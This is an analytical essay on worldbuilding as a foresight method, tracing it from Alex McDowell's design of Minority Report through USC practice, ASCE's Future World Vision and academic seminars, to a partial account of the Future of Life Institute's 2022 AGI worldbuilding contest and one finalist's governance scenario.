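# Worldbuilding as a Foresight Method, from Alex McDowell to the Future of Life Institute's AI Contest

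## From film design to foresight, 1999 to 2012

Worldbuilding is the construction of a detailed and internally consistent fictional world. Novelists and game designers use it to create settings for their stories. In foresight, it is used to explore how technology, politics, the economy and daily life might fit together in a possible future. The foresight method owes most to Alex McDowell, a British production designer (the person responsible for how a film's places and objects look), who developed it while working on Steven Spielberg's *Minority Report* (2002) and later taught it at the University of Southern California (USC). Futures researchers adapted it. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, ran a worldbuilding contest for hopeful futures with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do roughly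 the full range of human intellectual work.

A storyworld is a built world, with its places, rules, institutions and people, in which many different stories could take place. Foresight is organised thinking about possible futures, meant to inform present decisions. Its practitioners used imagined worlds long before film designers took an interest in them. Zaidi (2019), in *Worldbuilding in Science Fiction, Foresight and Design*, calls making and using images of the future a cornerstone of the field, and remarks that the organisations now turning to science fiction for strategy often do not know this. In design fiction, a related practice, designers make objects, images or short films from an imagined world so that people can examine a technology in use before it exists.

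A worldbuilder assumes that a change has happened and asks how everything around it would differ. In *An Introduction to Alex McDowell's "World Building"*, the computer scientist Noah Wardrip-Fruin describes the question behind *Minority Report* as how the Washington area would change if violent crime all but disappeared. The answers, such as where people live, how they travel and who advertises to them, must be consistent with one another, but they carry no probabilities, and the world they describe can be very unlikely. A forecaster, by contrast, gives probabilities. He or she might put the chance that murder will be rare in Washington in 2054 at one in twenty, and in 2054 somebody could score that forecast. A scenario usually follows one course of events and belongs to a contrasting set. In one scenario the police might acquire a machine that prevents murders, while in another the courts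 forbid it.

### The world of *Minority Report*

Minority Report adapts a 1956 short story by Philip K. Dick in which the police use psychics' predictions to arrest murderers before they kill. Spielberg wanted its setting to look like a real future. In 1999 the producer Walter Parkes put him in touch with the Global Business Network, a scenario-planning consultancy led by Peter Schwartz. The consultancy brought a group of experts to a hotel in Santa Monica to think about the year 2054.

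In the usual account, fifteen experts met for three days. McDowell's *Notes following the Science in Hollywood* (2003), written within four years of the event, give a dozen experts and two days. SlashFilm's *What Went Down At Steven Spielberg's "Idea Summit"*, a digest of the participants' recollections a decade after the film, also gives two days. McDowell calls the participants "science experts", but one of them, the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, remembered a more mixed group. In *A Minority within the Minority*, he counts himself as one of only two scientists or technologists on a team that included an anthropologist and a specialist in city planning.

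There was no script yet, but according to McDowell's notes, the director, producers, writer and designers had first laid out which areas of the future they wanted to discuss and what limits the story set. The art department had also prepared a package of images in the direction Spielberg seemed to favour. The experts supported some of these ideas and debunked others, and the filmmakers then changed both the story and the design. McDowell and the prop master spent a day watching demonstrations at the MIT Media Lab, a research laboratory for new technology. The designers also talked to architects, and to scientists at companies that had paid to place their products in the film.

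McDowell hired John Underkoffler from the Media Lab, first as a consultant on gesture recognition and then as science adviser until the end of production. Underkoffler took questions from across the production, from the storyboard artist to the actors. According to MIT News, he also worked out a "future history" during the script revisions, trying to determine how political and social forces would shape the technology. McDowell collected the decisions about architecture, economy, politics and machines in an 80-page guide that the crew nicknamed the "2054 bible".

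A production designer normally joins a film once the script is final and designs only the places that will appear on screen. McDowell has recalled that Spielberg hired him on the same day as the screenwriter, Scott Frank, and that there was no complete script for a year. In the meantime, his team designed a whole city. McDowell has said that if Spielberg had sent Tom Cruise left through a doorway instead of right, the designers would have known what was on the other side.

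This changed where scenes could come from. McDowell gave an example to the design magazine Dezeen in about 2015, in *Minority Report made today's technology possible*. The city had a high-rise district across the Potomac, so the designers gave it driverless cars that travel vertically as well as horizontally, and the writers got the idea for a chase scene from the cars.

A press account from the time of the release, Chavan's (2002) *Minority Report: Washington In 2054*, gives the opposite order. It reports that "the chase scenes required hyper-futuristic high-rise buildings", because without tall buildings nobody would need the magnetic guideways on which the cars run. By this account, the filmmakers wanted a chase and worked backwards to a city that would justify one.

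It is hard to decide between the two accounts, and McDowell's own early version falls between them. In 2003 he wrote that design and script began at the same time and could "cross pollinate", and that the story ultimately drove many of the most significant decisions. He claims more firmly in later tellings that the world came before the story. Wardrip-Fruin also notes that nobody on the production yet called the work worldbuilding. In both accounts of the chase, a spectacular car needs a road, the road needs towers, and somebody has to explain why Washington has towers. This demand for reasons matters more for foresight than whether the world or the story came first, and it is the part of the process that could be used outside film.

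The method had limits inside the industry. The designers argued for transparent, flexible screens and got them. They also thought it was wrong, on scientific grounds, for Cruise to wear data gloves at his computer. And they thought the telephones of 2054 shouldn't resemble those of 2002, since engineers were telling them that a phone would soon fit into jewellery or clothing. According to McDowell's notes, Spielberg overruled them on both because he needed things that an audience would recognise without explanation and that an actor could touch.

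### Prediction, influence and the hundred patents

Journalists have credited *Minority Report* with foreseeing touch interfaces, driverless cars, personalised advertising and much else. Some of its makers also say that it helped bring these things about. Overthinking It's *Minority Report and Prescient Technology* (2012) notes the irony that seeing the future does nothing to change it in the plot, while the film's reception suggests that it can.

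Hieroglyph's *Inside Minority Report's "Idea Summit," Visionaries Saw the Future* (2012) reproduces a passage from *Wired* in which Schwartz recalled that he and Spielberg wanted "a new set of vernacular images of the future", because until then people had only *Blade Runner* and *2001* to refer to. The planners' goal was not quite to predict the future, so the film could succeed by getting people to talk about it, which it did.

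Claims about the film's influence usually cite a number of patents. According to McDowell's biography at the USC World Building Media Lab, his design for the film "is believed to have resulted in nearly 100 patents", but the biography doesn't specify who believes this. In his lecture at the World Architecture Festival in Singapore, which Dezeen reported, McDowell spoke of more than 100 patents for ideas first floated in the film. A portfolio page for the project, *2054 Future Reality*, describes the film as "connected to over 100 patents and innovations". These are different claims, since a patent on an idea that appeared first in the film did not necessarily result from it, and a "connection" could be almost anything. All three come from McDowell or organisations promoting his work. None includes a list, a patent number or the name of an inventor who credits the film. There appears to be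 no independent count, and until there is one, the figure should not be treated as evidence of the film's influence.

The gesture interface is a much better case because its history is on record. Cruise's character stands before a transparent screen and sorts video evidence by moving his hands. Kirby (2010), in *The Future Is Now*, a study of how filmmakers and their science consultants promote new technologies, traces the interface to Underkoffler's doctoral research at MIT. McDowell and the prop master saw that work on their tour of the Media Lab and hired him a few months later. Lanier believed that the film's interface gloves and its advertisements that incorporate passers-by were his own demonstrations with a "design makeover", and added that engineers already considered the gloves out of date. McDowell has traced the personalised advertising to Amazon's book recommendations. In *demoware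 on a Spielberg budget*, a review from the film's opening days, Wright (2002) admired the execution but found none of the interface ideas particularly new. He saw debts to MIT, Xerox's research centre PARC, IBM and Stanford.

The film displayed work that was already under way, which weakens the claim that it influenced later products. If a film and a later product both draw on work from the same laboratories, they will resemble each other whether or not the film had any influence. Wardrip-Fruin credits the film's interface with influencing Apple's iPad and Microsoft's Kinect, but he offers no evidence beyond the resemblance. The same caution applies to anything the designers learned from the sponsors' scientists, because a film that borrows from companies' research plans ought to look like their later products.

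The gestural interface in Minority Report did lead to a working product. Underkoffler treated it as a research project. He worked out a gestural language, drawing on sign language, the hand signals of police assault teams and air traffic controllers, and the Kodály system for teaching musical notes. He wrote a dictionary and manuals for it, although only a fraction of the language reached the screen. He also included a flaw: when Cruise moves to shake another character's outstretched hand, all the data slide into a corner of the display. The joke also addressed the worry that such a system might not be sensitive enough to be useful. After the film's release, companies and other organisations asked him and McDowell whether the interface was real and whether they could pay to have it built. The money let Underkoffler found Oblong Industries and build a working version, which led to a development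 contract with the defence company Raytheon.

That is influence on funding and attention for a technology that already existed. Kirby's evidence for it comes largely from Underkoffler, who had every reason to think the film decisive, and one case cannot show whether somebody would have backed gesture interfaces without the film. McDowell's view that gesture recognition "would not have evolved the way that it has" without the film may be right about the details of its development, but nobody has measured this.

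There is also little to compare the film's record with. A writer in American Scientist looked for a comprehensive study of how often science fiction correctly predicts technical advances and had so far found only isolated cases and anecdotes. Lists of the film's successes are not comprehensive either, and they seldom mention the telephones.

### The parallel origin of design fiction

Kirby's study also gave a name to what Underkoffler had made, the diegetic prototype. This is a technology that exists only inside a story (which film scholars call the diegesis) but works there, and the characters who use it take it for granted. Unlike real prototypes, which break down and cost money, a fictional one always works, and the plot can show an audience that it is feasible, needed and benign. Kirby's opening example is *Threshold*, a 1981 film about an artificial heart whose consultants included Robert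 Jarvik, who had invented one. Surgeons implanted Jarvik's device in a patient the following year.

Kirby chose his cases to show how people construct such prototypes, so they provide little evidence of how often the attempt fails. They do show that the makers intend to persuade. Promoters of a technology write in scenes that demonstrate the need for it and keep out scenes that would make it look risky. This conflicts with foresight, which is meant to examine risks as much as benefits. *Minority Report* makes the interface that the callers wanted to buy look alluring, but it also shows a police unit using it to imprison people for murders they have not committed.

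Designers were meanwhile arriving at similar ideas. In 2005 or 2006 Julian Bleecker, a technologist then teaching at USC, heard Paul Dourish present a draft paper, written with Genevieve Bell, on how science fiction shapes the technologies that engineers build. Bleecker began a response that outgrew the journal it was meant for. Futuryst's *Object Oriented Futuring* (2008), a report of one of his talks, describes him as already using Kirby's term and comparing the designed object to a film prop, which helps move a story forward. He released the finished essay in March 2009 and introduced it on his design studio's blog in Near Future Laboratory's *Design Fiction* (2009). There he defined design fiction as "making things that tell stories" and contrasted it with futures in which every device is merely faster, smaller and cheaper.

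The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling became design fiction's best-known advocate. He wrote a cover story for the magazine *Interactions* and, in Slate's *Bruce Sterling on Design Fictions* (2012), defined design fiction as "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change". In remarks that Near Future Laboratory (2025) posted, he credited Bleecker with inventing the term and said that many people had been doing something like design fiction before then without knowing how to do it on purpose.

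Design fiction and McDowell's practice thus developed separately, though partly on the same campus and with the same film to draw on. In both, people consider a technology as part of someone's ordinary day and work out ideas by making props, sets or videos. A designer who has to build a telephone for 2054, for example, must decide who carries it and why.

Design fiction works at a smaller scale than McDowell's worldbuilding. Sterling told Slate that design fiction "tells worlds rather than stories", which sounds like McDowell, but in the same answer he said that its purpose is to make people concentrate on objects and services instead of entire worlds or political trends. He thought a future gadget was easier to discuss than a future government, whereas McDowell's team had to work out the government as well. The distinction has since become less clear. *Experiencing the Future Mundane* (Crabtree,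 Lodge and colleagues, 2024) treats world-building as one branch of design fiction, in which people can enter the imagined setting and handle its objects, and distinguishes it from the branch that tells a story about them.

### From the studio to the university

McDowell had wanted to make the arrangement permanent almost as soon as the film was finished. In notes written in 2003, after a meeting on science in Hollywood, he proposed an office that would track films in development and bring in scientists before shooting started, because changes after that point are expensive. He also described games and interactive media as the richest field for such work.

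In October 2008 McDowell founded the World Building Institute, which ran a recurring festival called the Science of Fiction and invited designers, scientists, executives and high school students to the same events. By then he was also a visiting artist at the MIT Media Lab, where he was designing a robot opera. According to a profile in MIT News, he pictured film, games and publishing as a single "multilayered, mandala-like production world". He later used the mandala as his diagram for an imagined society. In 2012, after two decades of designing films, he joined USC as a professor.

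## McDowell's method at USC and its use by futures researchers, from 2012

At USC, McDowell taught students to build worlds that were not meant for films. Zaidi's master's thesis, *Building Brave New Worlds* (2017), lists some of the results: a project on sustainable transport sponsored by Ford, refugee camps of the future for the Obama White House, and life in 2036 in Makoko, a floating settlement in Lagos. McDowell also founded Experimental Design, a Los Angeles studio that built worlds for clients. Film designers can use the plot to decide which parts of a world need detail. Builders working for an engineering society or a foundation have no plot, so they need another way to decide what to work out and when to stop.

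### From an origin question to a street corner

In McDowell's method, the builders start with an origin question, which can be very simple, and then decide where and when the world is set. They move the world away from the present with provocations that start with "what if" or "why not". They take these to experts and sort what they learn on the mandala, a circular diagram with a society's domains arranged around it and the scales of life running from the rim to the centre.

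McDowell and the futurist Peter von Stackelberg, whom Zaidi quotes, describe the mandala as a horizontal slice through the world that shows how its main parts connect. The builders then take vertical "core samples", following one subject down from the region to the city, the neighbourhood and the street corner. They invent people who live there, write short stories about them, and make images or models of the things these people use. Experts and clients comment, and the builders revise. The order is loose, because a story written late can show that an early answer was wrong.

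It is unclear how tightly facts constrain McDowell's worlds. He told The New Yorker that the worst kind of worldbuilding is when people say "We have to work with the facts", yet he also calls his worlds logic-driven and rooted in deep research. These statements are compatible if builders may start from any assumption but must then use research to work out what follows from it. For example, a builder may assume a city without cars, but has to find out how its hospitals would get their supplies.

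Students at USC learned McDowell's method on Rilao, an invented city that combined Los Angeles and Rio de Janeiro. They could research both real cities, but not how a combination of the two would house or govern people. In 2015, McDowell and von Stackelberg used Rilao and *Minority Report* as their two cases when they presented the method to futures researchers.

### A city of fifty million

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) hired McDowell's studio for Future World Vision, a project to explore how engineering might change over the coming decades and prepare engineers and students for those changes. The plan covered five settings: a floating city, a dense mega city, a rural city, an Arctic city and one off the Earth. The project's research lead described the work on the mega city in *Toward Civic Co-production* (2022). The city was to house 50 million people in 2070, with a geography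 loosely based on Los Angeles, and engineers would explore it as a virtual reality game.

In slides from the project, ASCE (2020) asked how a city could become dense enough for so many people while keeping its historic character, nearby green space and a variety of lifestyles and economies. The slides divide the city into six districts, including a historic core, densified suburbs and a sector for energy and agriculture. They also show it at three dates: 2020 as research, 2045 as "informed speculation" and 2070 as vision. Including the middle date addresses a common complaint, repeated in Zaidi's later article, that many scenarios show a future without explaining how it came about.

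The team devised its "what if" questions in sessions with experts and from its own early research. Examples included "What if every part of the city were accessible by public transport?" and "What if cities grew and shrank in response to their environments?" Another question was about transport that runs vertically as well as horizontally, which McDowell's designers had already included in the Washington of 2054 in *Minority Report*.

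The mandala for this project had five domains: politics, ecology, economy, culture and infrastructure. Regional matters went at the edge, and effects on neighbourhoods and individuals went towards the centre. The client's interests formed another set of headings: climate change, construction and materials, policy, alternative energy, and artificial intelligence and autonomy.

Over nine months the team interviewed nearly fifty experts in fields including affordable housing, robotics and indoor air quality, and rewrote its research questions as the answers came in. The team took questions about waste first to waste engineers, but also invited comments from people in disaster response, aeronautics and energy efficiency. *Toward Civic Co-production* presents this mix of expertise as one of the main benefits, since experts in such fields seldom work together and may use a word like "risk" in different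 senses.

The writers meanwhile produced short science fiction about residents of different districts. They treated these stories as prototypes, meaning trials of a design that take little effort. While the researchers looked for an energy grid that could supply 50 million people safely and without adding carbon, the writers asked what residents would see of it when they left home in the morning. A grid that worked technically could still put a substation outside somebody's bedroom. Zaidi points out that the novelist N. K. Jemisin does something similar. Before starting a novel, she sometimes writes a story with a different plot and characters in the same world, and finds gaps in that world as she writes.

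The client and the experts commented in workshops spread over about a year, and the designers reshaped green spaces and walkways in response. Players can still leave comments in the finished city, but their comments do not change its design. The method has no rule for when a world is good enough, so the budget determines when revision stops. The research lead admits that the client largely decided how much time went into revision.

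### One question across the mandala

One of the team's questions was "What if streets served other purposes beyond transportation?" The answers that follow are invented, to show how the diagram works.

Suppose that by 2070 the city has closed most residential streets to through traffic. Under ecology, the builders replace asphalt with trees and open soil, which cool the street and absorb rain but need water in a dry climate. Under infrastructure, roots damage pipes and delivery vans lose their route. Under economics, stallholders want the land, and landlords raise the rent on flats that now overlook a garden. Under politics, the builders must decide whether the old transport department or a new council of residents will settle these claims. Under culture, they give one street a night market, which is popular but keeps the people who live above it awake.

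Each scale adds different problems. Food and goods for 50 million people still arrive from ports and farms, so the region needs depots at the city's edge. The city needs a few wide corridors for freight and public transport. The neighbourhood needs small vehicles for the last few hundred metres. The builders put one person at the centre of the mandala, a woman of eighty who depends on deliveries for her dialysis machine.

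A core sample follows one of her deliveries from the port towards her door, but the delivery can't get past the night market. The builders can keep a lane clear, move the market or open a clinic nearby, and each choice changes the answer to another question about the world. Keeping a lane clear, for instance, requires someone with the authority to move stallholders out of it.

A transport engineer and a student of street culture could both miss this conflict if they worked separately. The mandala is useful in practice because it makes them compare their work. The exercise doesn't show which of the three repairs is best.

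### Working back from a preferred world

McDowell has described his aim as using fiction to stimulate new thinking, then applying the discoveries to decisions in the present. Zaidi wanted a tool for people trying to bring about a particular future. She wrote for transition design, a young field whose members plan long-term changes towards a sustainable society, and she drew more on the habits of science fiction authors than on film. Her model, the Seven Foundations of Worldbuilding, divides a society into philosophical, political, economic, environmental, scientific and technological, social, and artistic foundations. She thought the mandala too concerned with what a camera would see, such as architecture and costumes, which in her model are consequences of the foundations.

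The user first describes a preferred society at a chosen date under all seven headings, then the present in the same way, and finally works backwards to fill in the stages between them. Foresight practitioners call this backcasting. Zaidi puts the preferred future first because people who begin with the present tend to extend it into the future. For each stage, the user also decides what to create, destroy and preserve. In her example, a city that replaces private petrol cars with a shared electric fleet builds charging stations, removes petrol stations and keeps its main roads, with some adjustment. She recommends making at least four preferred futures, because people tend to see a smaller set as a good one, a bad one and a neutral one.

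Zaidi's worked example leads to 2047 in ten-year steps. It includes a tiered basic income, a council with one elected member for each foundation, and a rule that citizens must show they understand the issues before they vote. Many people would see that last rule as a reason to avoid this future. Zaidi offers the example as one possibility among many, but her model has no procedure for deciding whose preferences count.

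She also drew a thirty-year path from the United States of 2017 to the society of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. She took some encouragement from it, because if such a far-fetched state is within reach, sustainable ones may be too. But anyone free to fill in seven headings as they like can connect the present to almost any future, so drawing a path is weak evidence that a society could follow it.

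### Building a world to examine its builders

In *Building Possible Worlds*, Fischer and Mehnert (2021) focus on the images of the future that people hold now, rather than trying to learn about the future that will one day be the present, which nobody can observe. These images already affect research budgets and government policy, as happened with nanotechnology, a loose group of techniques that got a common meaning largely from shared hopes and fears. Such images usually describe a technology and leave out the society around it. A group that builds that society has to state assumptions it would otherwise leave unspoken.

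For the procedure they turned to Mark Wolf, a scholar of imaginary worlds, who divides worldbuilding into three phases:

1. In invention, the builders decide how their world departs from ours. They may change only names, or culture (objects, customs, institutions), or nature, or, at the deepest level, physical and social laws.
2. In completeness, they give each invention a context. If there is a new device, they ask who can get it, what it can do and how people use it.
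3. In creation, they fix the relations between these elements, until the world has a logic that its own authors must obey.

Fischer and Mehnert illustrate this with a three-month seminar in Berlin in 2018 and 2019. Sixteen students collected images of the future of artificial intelligence, medicine and smart cities. They began with questions such as what would follow from a device that could edit anyone's genes on demand, and traced three rounds of consequences, each following from the last. From these they made a timeline and wrote very short stories about invented historical events. They then filled in worksheets on the world's objects, inhabitants, places, timeline and laws, and mapped the connections on a wall with string. After agreeing to obey the world's rules, each student wrote a story set in it, and three students checked the stories for consistency.

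The result was a largely deserted Earth in 2050. The fortunate live in domed cities, and the people outside need bodily enhancements that only the cities can supply. The scenario has little value as a forecast, and most of its parts are familiar from other science fiction. Fischer and Mehnert were more interested in the assumptions the students had never discussed. The students had assumed that scarcity leads to conflict, when it might also lead people to cooperate. They had also assumed that private companies would still sell the solutions after the catastrophe, that those solutions would always be technical, and that people without paid work would find life meaningless. They had chosen water scarcity deliberately, but their landscape was the desert of popular imagination rather than a Europe that had dried out.

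Another group of researchers took a more systematic approach. In 2024 the astrobiologist Jacob Haqq-Misra and two colleagues constructed ten scenarios for the Earth a thousand years from now, to study what signs of technology a distant observer might detect. They varied a set of factors, kept the consistent combinations, and asked how the inhabitants of each world would meet their needs. From the answers they derived each world's technosphere, the sum of its technology and the traces it leaves. A reader can follow their choices from factor to world more easily than those of a film designer or a seminar. But the researchers still chose the factors, so anything they left out is also missing from the worlds.

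### Gaps filled with the present

No builder can specify everything, and readers fill in what is missing from the world they know. Unless told otherwise, they expect an imagined country to have gravity and money. Scholars of narrative call this the principle of minimal departure. *Futures Literacy through Narrative*, which draws on work with the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes it as a cognitive bias that affects how people anticipate the future. Builders have the same habit. A team may believe it has designed the world of 2070 when it has designed only a few features and left the rest as it is today.

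Fischer and Mehnert accept this and make it the object of study. If the builders fill gaps with whatever they consider natural, the group can go back to what they filled in and question the assumptions it reveals. Fischer and Mehnert add that the group's time and culture shape its reflection as much as its speculation, so it will catch only some of these assumptions.

This is a good reply for a seminar meant for self-examination, but it does little for ASCE, which wanted to learn how its members' work might change. For ASCE, an unnoticed piece of the present in an imagined future is an error. Zaidi's remedy, to start from the preferred future, seems to help less than she hoped. Writing in 2017, when enthusiasm for blockchain (the shared digital ledger behind Bitcoin) was near its height, she imagined a 2047 in which people use it to set basic income levels, organise society and manage climate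 migration.

Adding detail can leave fewer gaps for builders to fill with assumptions from the present. The novelist M. John Harrison, however, objects to worldbuilding itself. In a passage that Zaidi reproduces, he calls it "the great clomping foot of nerdism" and an attempt to survey exhaustively a place that isn't there, which leaves the reader nothing to do. Zaidi contrasts him with William Gibson, who works out far more of a world than he explains so that his characters have something solid to react to. That is a better answer for a novelist than for a planner. Detail does expose contradictions, as the dialysis delivery did, but it can also make a future feel more probable than it is, an effect that psychologists have studied in experiments on vivid scenarios.

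### Whose futures, and with what effect

Critics of speculative design have long asked whose futures get imagined, and by whom. The people with time for such projects tend to be educated and comfortable, and they may treat as a future danger something that poorer people already live with. In *Seven science fictional affordances for technology assessment*, Eschrich, Finn and Wylie (2026) concede much of this about their own work at Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination, which brings together writers, artists and experts to make books of stories and essays about the future. They write that universities and people of above-average social and economic status are over-represented among the roughly 15 to 30 contributors to each book.

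They respond by publishing several visions together and presenting them as the start of a conversation. For a book on solar power, they divided the contributors into four teams, each with a different city. The stories can also show who loses. In one from an earlier book, Detroit builds a frame for a solar roof, and a homeowners' association threatens to evict a chronically ill woman for using her share of the space to shelter migrating birds. She and her daughter campaign to change the rule and lose the vote. The story raises the question of who makes the rules for the roof, which a diagram would not have done. However, a professional author imagined the woman's experience, and that is no substitute for asking people who have faced eviction.

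The problem is clearer in Future World Vision, because its client was a profession. ASCE's *What Is Future World Vision* (2022) describes the mega city as a future in which civil engineers lead in solving its problems. That may be a fair ambition for engineers, but residents might have preferred someone else to lead. Most participants were engineers or knew something about urban development. The research lead therefore does not claim that the method would give ordinary residents more say in planning, and warns that wider use of it could disguise continued exclusion in the language of community.

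In Saudi Arabia, a foundation asked McDowell's studio to imagine the next ten years of a Bedouin tribe that had settled and fallen into poverty. Zaidi reports that members of the tribe were able to consider alternatives for themselves, and that the project's sustainable housing and hardier crops were being put into practice. Her source is McDowell, and an account from the tribe would be stronger evidence.

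The evidence for the method generally has the same weakness, and most of it comes from practitioners describing their own projects. The research lead of Future World Vision concluded that storytelling had helped specialists talk to one another, but had no comparison group and found the effect on participants' influence difficult to judge. Zaidi had practitioners examine whether her model was usable and viable, which is a sensible test of a tool but doesn't show whether it improves decisions. Fischer and Mehnert identified their students' assumptions but did not measure whether the students changed their minds. Eschrich and colleagues say that they do not assess effectiveness or make claims about effects on readers or policy, because they did not collect the systematic data this would require.

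No study appears to have given planners the same brief, had some build a world and others write ordinary scenarios, and compared what each group noticed or later did. The closest available evidence is a report that worldbuilding has been used in planning. *Engineering The Future*, a trade-press article in Informed Infrastructure, presents Future World Vision as the entire premise of a resilience project in Fort Myers, Florida. If this is accurate, engineers took its virtual city seriously enough to use it in planning a real one. Nobody seems to have examined what they would have proposed without it, so it is unclear whether it improved the plan.

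## The Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest

In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute launched a worldbuilding contest open to anyone, with prizes for plausible and appealing worlds set in 2045. The contest came mainly from the institute's aim of ensuring that powerful technologies benefit life on Earth, which it regards as half of its mission. The other half is preventing catastrophe, and people often describe the institute as an existential risk organisation.

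The institute had four goals: to get people thinking more positively about the future, to find ideas for its policy work and other projects, to meet collaborators outside its network, and to improve its messaging. Messaging was a problem because a vivid picture of disaster can make people reject a technology outright, however unlikely the disaster is. Communicators usually pair such warnings with something hopeful, but the institute thought too few people had worked out what a good future with AGI would contain.

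An earlier exercise gave reason to hope that the contest would produce policy ideas. In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a podcast episode made for the launch, Aguirre recalled a 2019 meeting where 40 or 50 people built a future world under similar rules. They came up with the idea of AI assistants that have a duty to act in their user's interest, as a doctor or lawyer does, and can't secretly work for another company. The idea led to two published papers, and Aguirre doubted that he and his colleagues would have thought of it without the exercise.

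### The task

Every entry had to accept these ground rules:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI is at least five years old.
- Technology is improving fast, and AI is changing one sector after another.
- Power remains in a stable but uneasy balance between the US, the EU and China.
- India, Africa and South America are quickly gaining influence.
- The world has had its troubles but has avoided major wars and global catastrophes.
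- Life in 2045 is no dystopia, and its prospects are good.

Yelizarova, who managed the contest, defined AGI as AI at least as good as a human at every task. The organisers chose 2045 because most people now living could expect to see it. They kept geopolitics close to the present so that entrants would concentrate on AI. The institute later edited the announcement to add that the rules were meant to make people work out how the world could avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets in power as AGI arrives.

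A team had to submit four things:

1. A timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events (such as an invention) and one data point (such as a rise in GDP) for each year. An incomplete timeline counted against an entry, and one with fewer than ten years disqualified it.
2. Two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in somebody's life in 2045.
3. Answers to fourteen questions, nearly all limited to 250 words.
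4. One new piece of art, video, music or other work that was not text.

Entrants first had to explain how AGI had stayed safe and under control. They then had to say whether one AI system was far more powerful than the rest, how the world had avoided arms races, who held power in the US, the EU and China, and whether wealth was more equally distributed than in 2022. They also had to describe a new social institution and give the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%. Finally, they had to name human rights that were less well respected than before, which made it hard to submit a world without people who were worse off.

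The institute wanted the four parts to fit together, and working on one can reveal a gap in another. Suppose a team answers that the poorest fifth of humanity can expect to live to 90. The team then has to add a cheap treatment to its timeline, with a date, and explain in its answer on inequality who paid for it. One of its stories might include a healthy great-grandmother looking for work. Aguirre's example was a character who gets into a self-driving car. The writer has to decide who owns the car and whether it reports a passenger who has been drinking.

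This is the same discipline as McDowell's core samples, with a fixed list of questions instead of the mandala. It can reveal contradictions, but not a mistaken belief that the team holds throughout. For example, a team that thinks AI safety is easy can write a timeline, two stories and fourteen answers that are fully consistent.

### Entries, judging and prize money

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams entered, made up of 352 people from 44 countries. The judges chose 20 finalists in May 2022. The public then had a month to comment on them, and the judges used the comments in ranking the finalists.

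Entries had to be plausible, aspirational and consistent with the ground rules. The institute did not say in its announcement how much each requirement would count. It asked the public for similar judgements, including how realistic a world was and how much they would enjoy living in it. Realism and appeal can conflict, since a writer can often make a world more pleasant by making it less likely.

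Sources disagree on the total prize money. The announcement listed eighteen ranked prizes: one of $20,000, two of $10,000, five of $2,000 and ten of $1,000. The judges could add up to five more of $2,000 each. That comes to $70,000 at most, yet the same announcement advertised more than $100,000. *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gave the total as up to $140,000.

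A bonus for teams is almost certainly the explanation. Aguirre said in the podcast that prizes would grow with team size, so that people wouldn't lose too much by sharing, and that a team of five would receive double. If teams of five had won every prize, the total would have been exactly $140,000. The amount the institute paid depended on the sizes of the winning teams.

The finalists imagined very different worlds. Rebecca Rapple of Portland, Oregon, described an AGI linked to nearly every human brain, and a currency that people earn by helping others and that loses value when hoarded. A team from Nairobi described more than a thousand AGIs, each raised like a human child, and "digital nations" that people can join from anywhere. Mako Yass of Auckland won first place for "To Light". "Peace Through Prophecy" and "Core Central" won the two second prizes.

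### Peace Through Prophecy

The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023) credits "Peace Through Prophecy" to Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley. Wagner set out its argument on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement (Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*). Most governments responded poorly to COVID-19, a danger that experts had described for decades, so he sees little hope that they would manage AGI. Many people concerned with AI safety therefore want to bypass governments by building a superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend and using it to stop dangerous rivals. Wagner calls this a decent plan A, but his world explores a plan B in which governments become competent first.

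The change begins in 2024 with a Chinese campaign to automate local administration. Most provinces do little more than put their services online. A few let AI models adjust tax rates, or combine AI with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. The price of a contract serves as an estimate of the event's probability. These experiments work better than expected. Neighbouring regions and rival countries copy them to get the same economic growth, and each reform makes the next easier to adopt.

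In the 2030s, governments take over the leading AI laboratories but pay little attention to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The armed forces rush to adopt AI. In 2038, American and Chinese military systems respond to ambiguous manoeuvres in the South China Sea by recommending more aggressive deployments. Each side's moves provoke the other's, and for about a day both countries believe they are being invaded. Talks end the crisis, which becomes known as the Flash Crash War.

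The fright leads to the Delhi Accords of 2040. Governments merge the top laboratories into a single Alignment Project, take control of chip factories and supercomputers, and ban dangerous research elsewhere. They also cap inequality and the pace of economic growth, so that no power has reason to fear being left behind. By 2045, companies and individuals can use roughly human-level AI online, but they have no access to the hardware or code. Slightly superhuman systems, with strict limits on their capacity, work on medicine and AI safety.

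AGI stays safe in this world because governments restrict it. Researchers have not solved alignment, and the Accords are meant to give them time. Several teams try different methods and attack one another's work, hoping to produce a limited superintelligence that can help with the next step. Wagner thinks even this world might fail.

Political power stays with the three blocs but shifts within them. China's provinces gain freedom from Beijing, and provincial governors come to dominate the party's Central Committee. Americans still elect Congress, but it debates a weighted index of measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP instead of passing laws directly. Traders bet on whether a proposed law would raise the index, and laws with a good forecast pass automatically if they are easy to understand and respect basic rights. This is a form of futarchy, a system in which voters or their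 representatives set goals and betting markets determine which policies to adopt.

The parts are mostly consistent. The crisis of 2038 doesn't break the rule against major wars, and the Accords come in 2040, the last year the rules allow for AGI to appear. But Wagner's description of 2045 as a "preposterously hot economy" is compatible with the cap on growth only if the cap is high.

The causal steps are harder to accept than the details. Reforms that work in one province don't always spread. A reader of Wagner's post cited Vaintrob's *Issues with Futarchy* (2021), which advises effective altruists not to spend resources promoting futarchy. The crisis of 2038 conveniently frightens everyone while doing little harm. Prediction markets then help governments see that alignment comes first, although markets should be especially unreliable on that question. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity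 will die out, so traders have little reason to correct the price.

### To Light and Core Central

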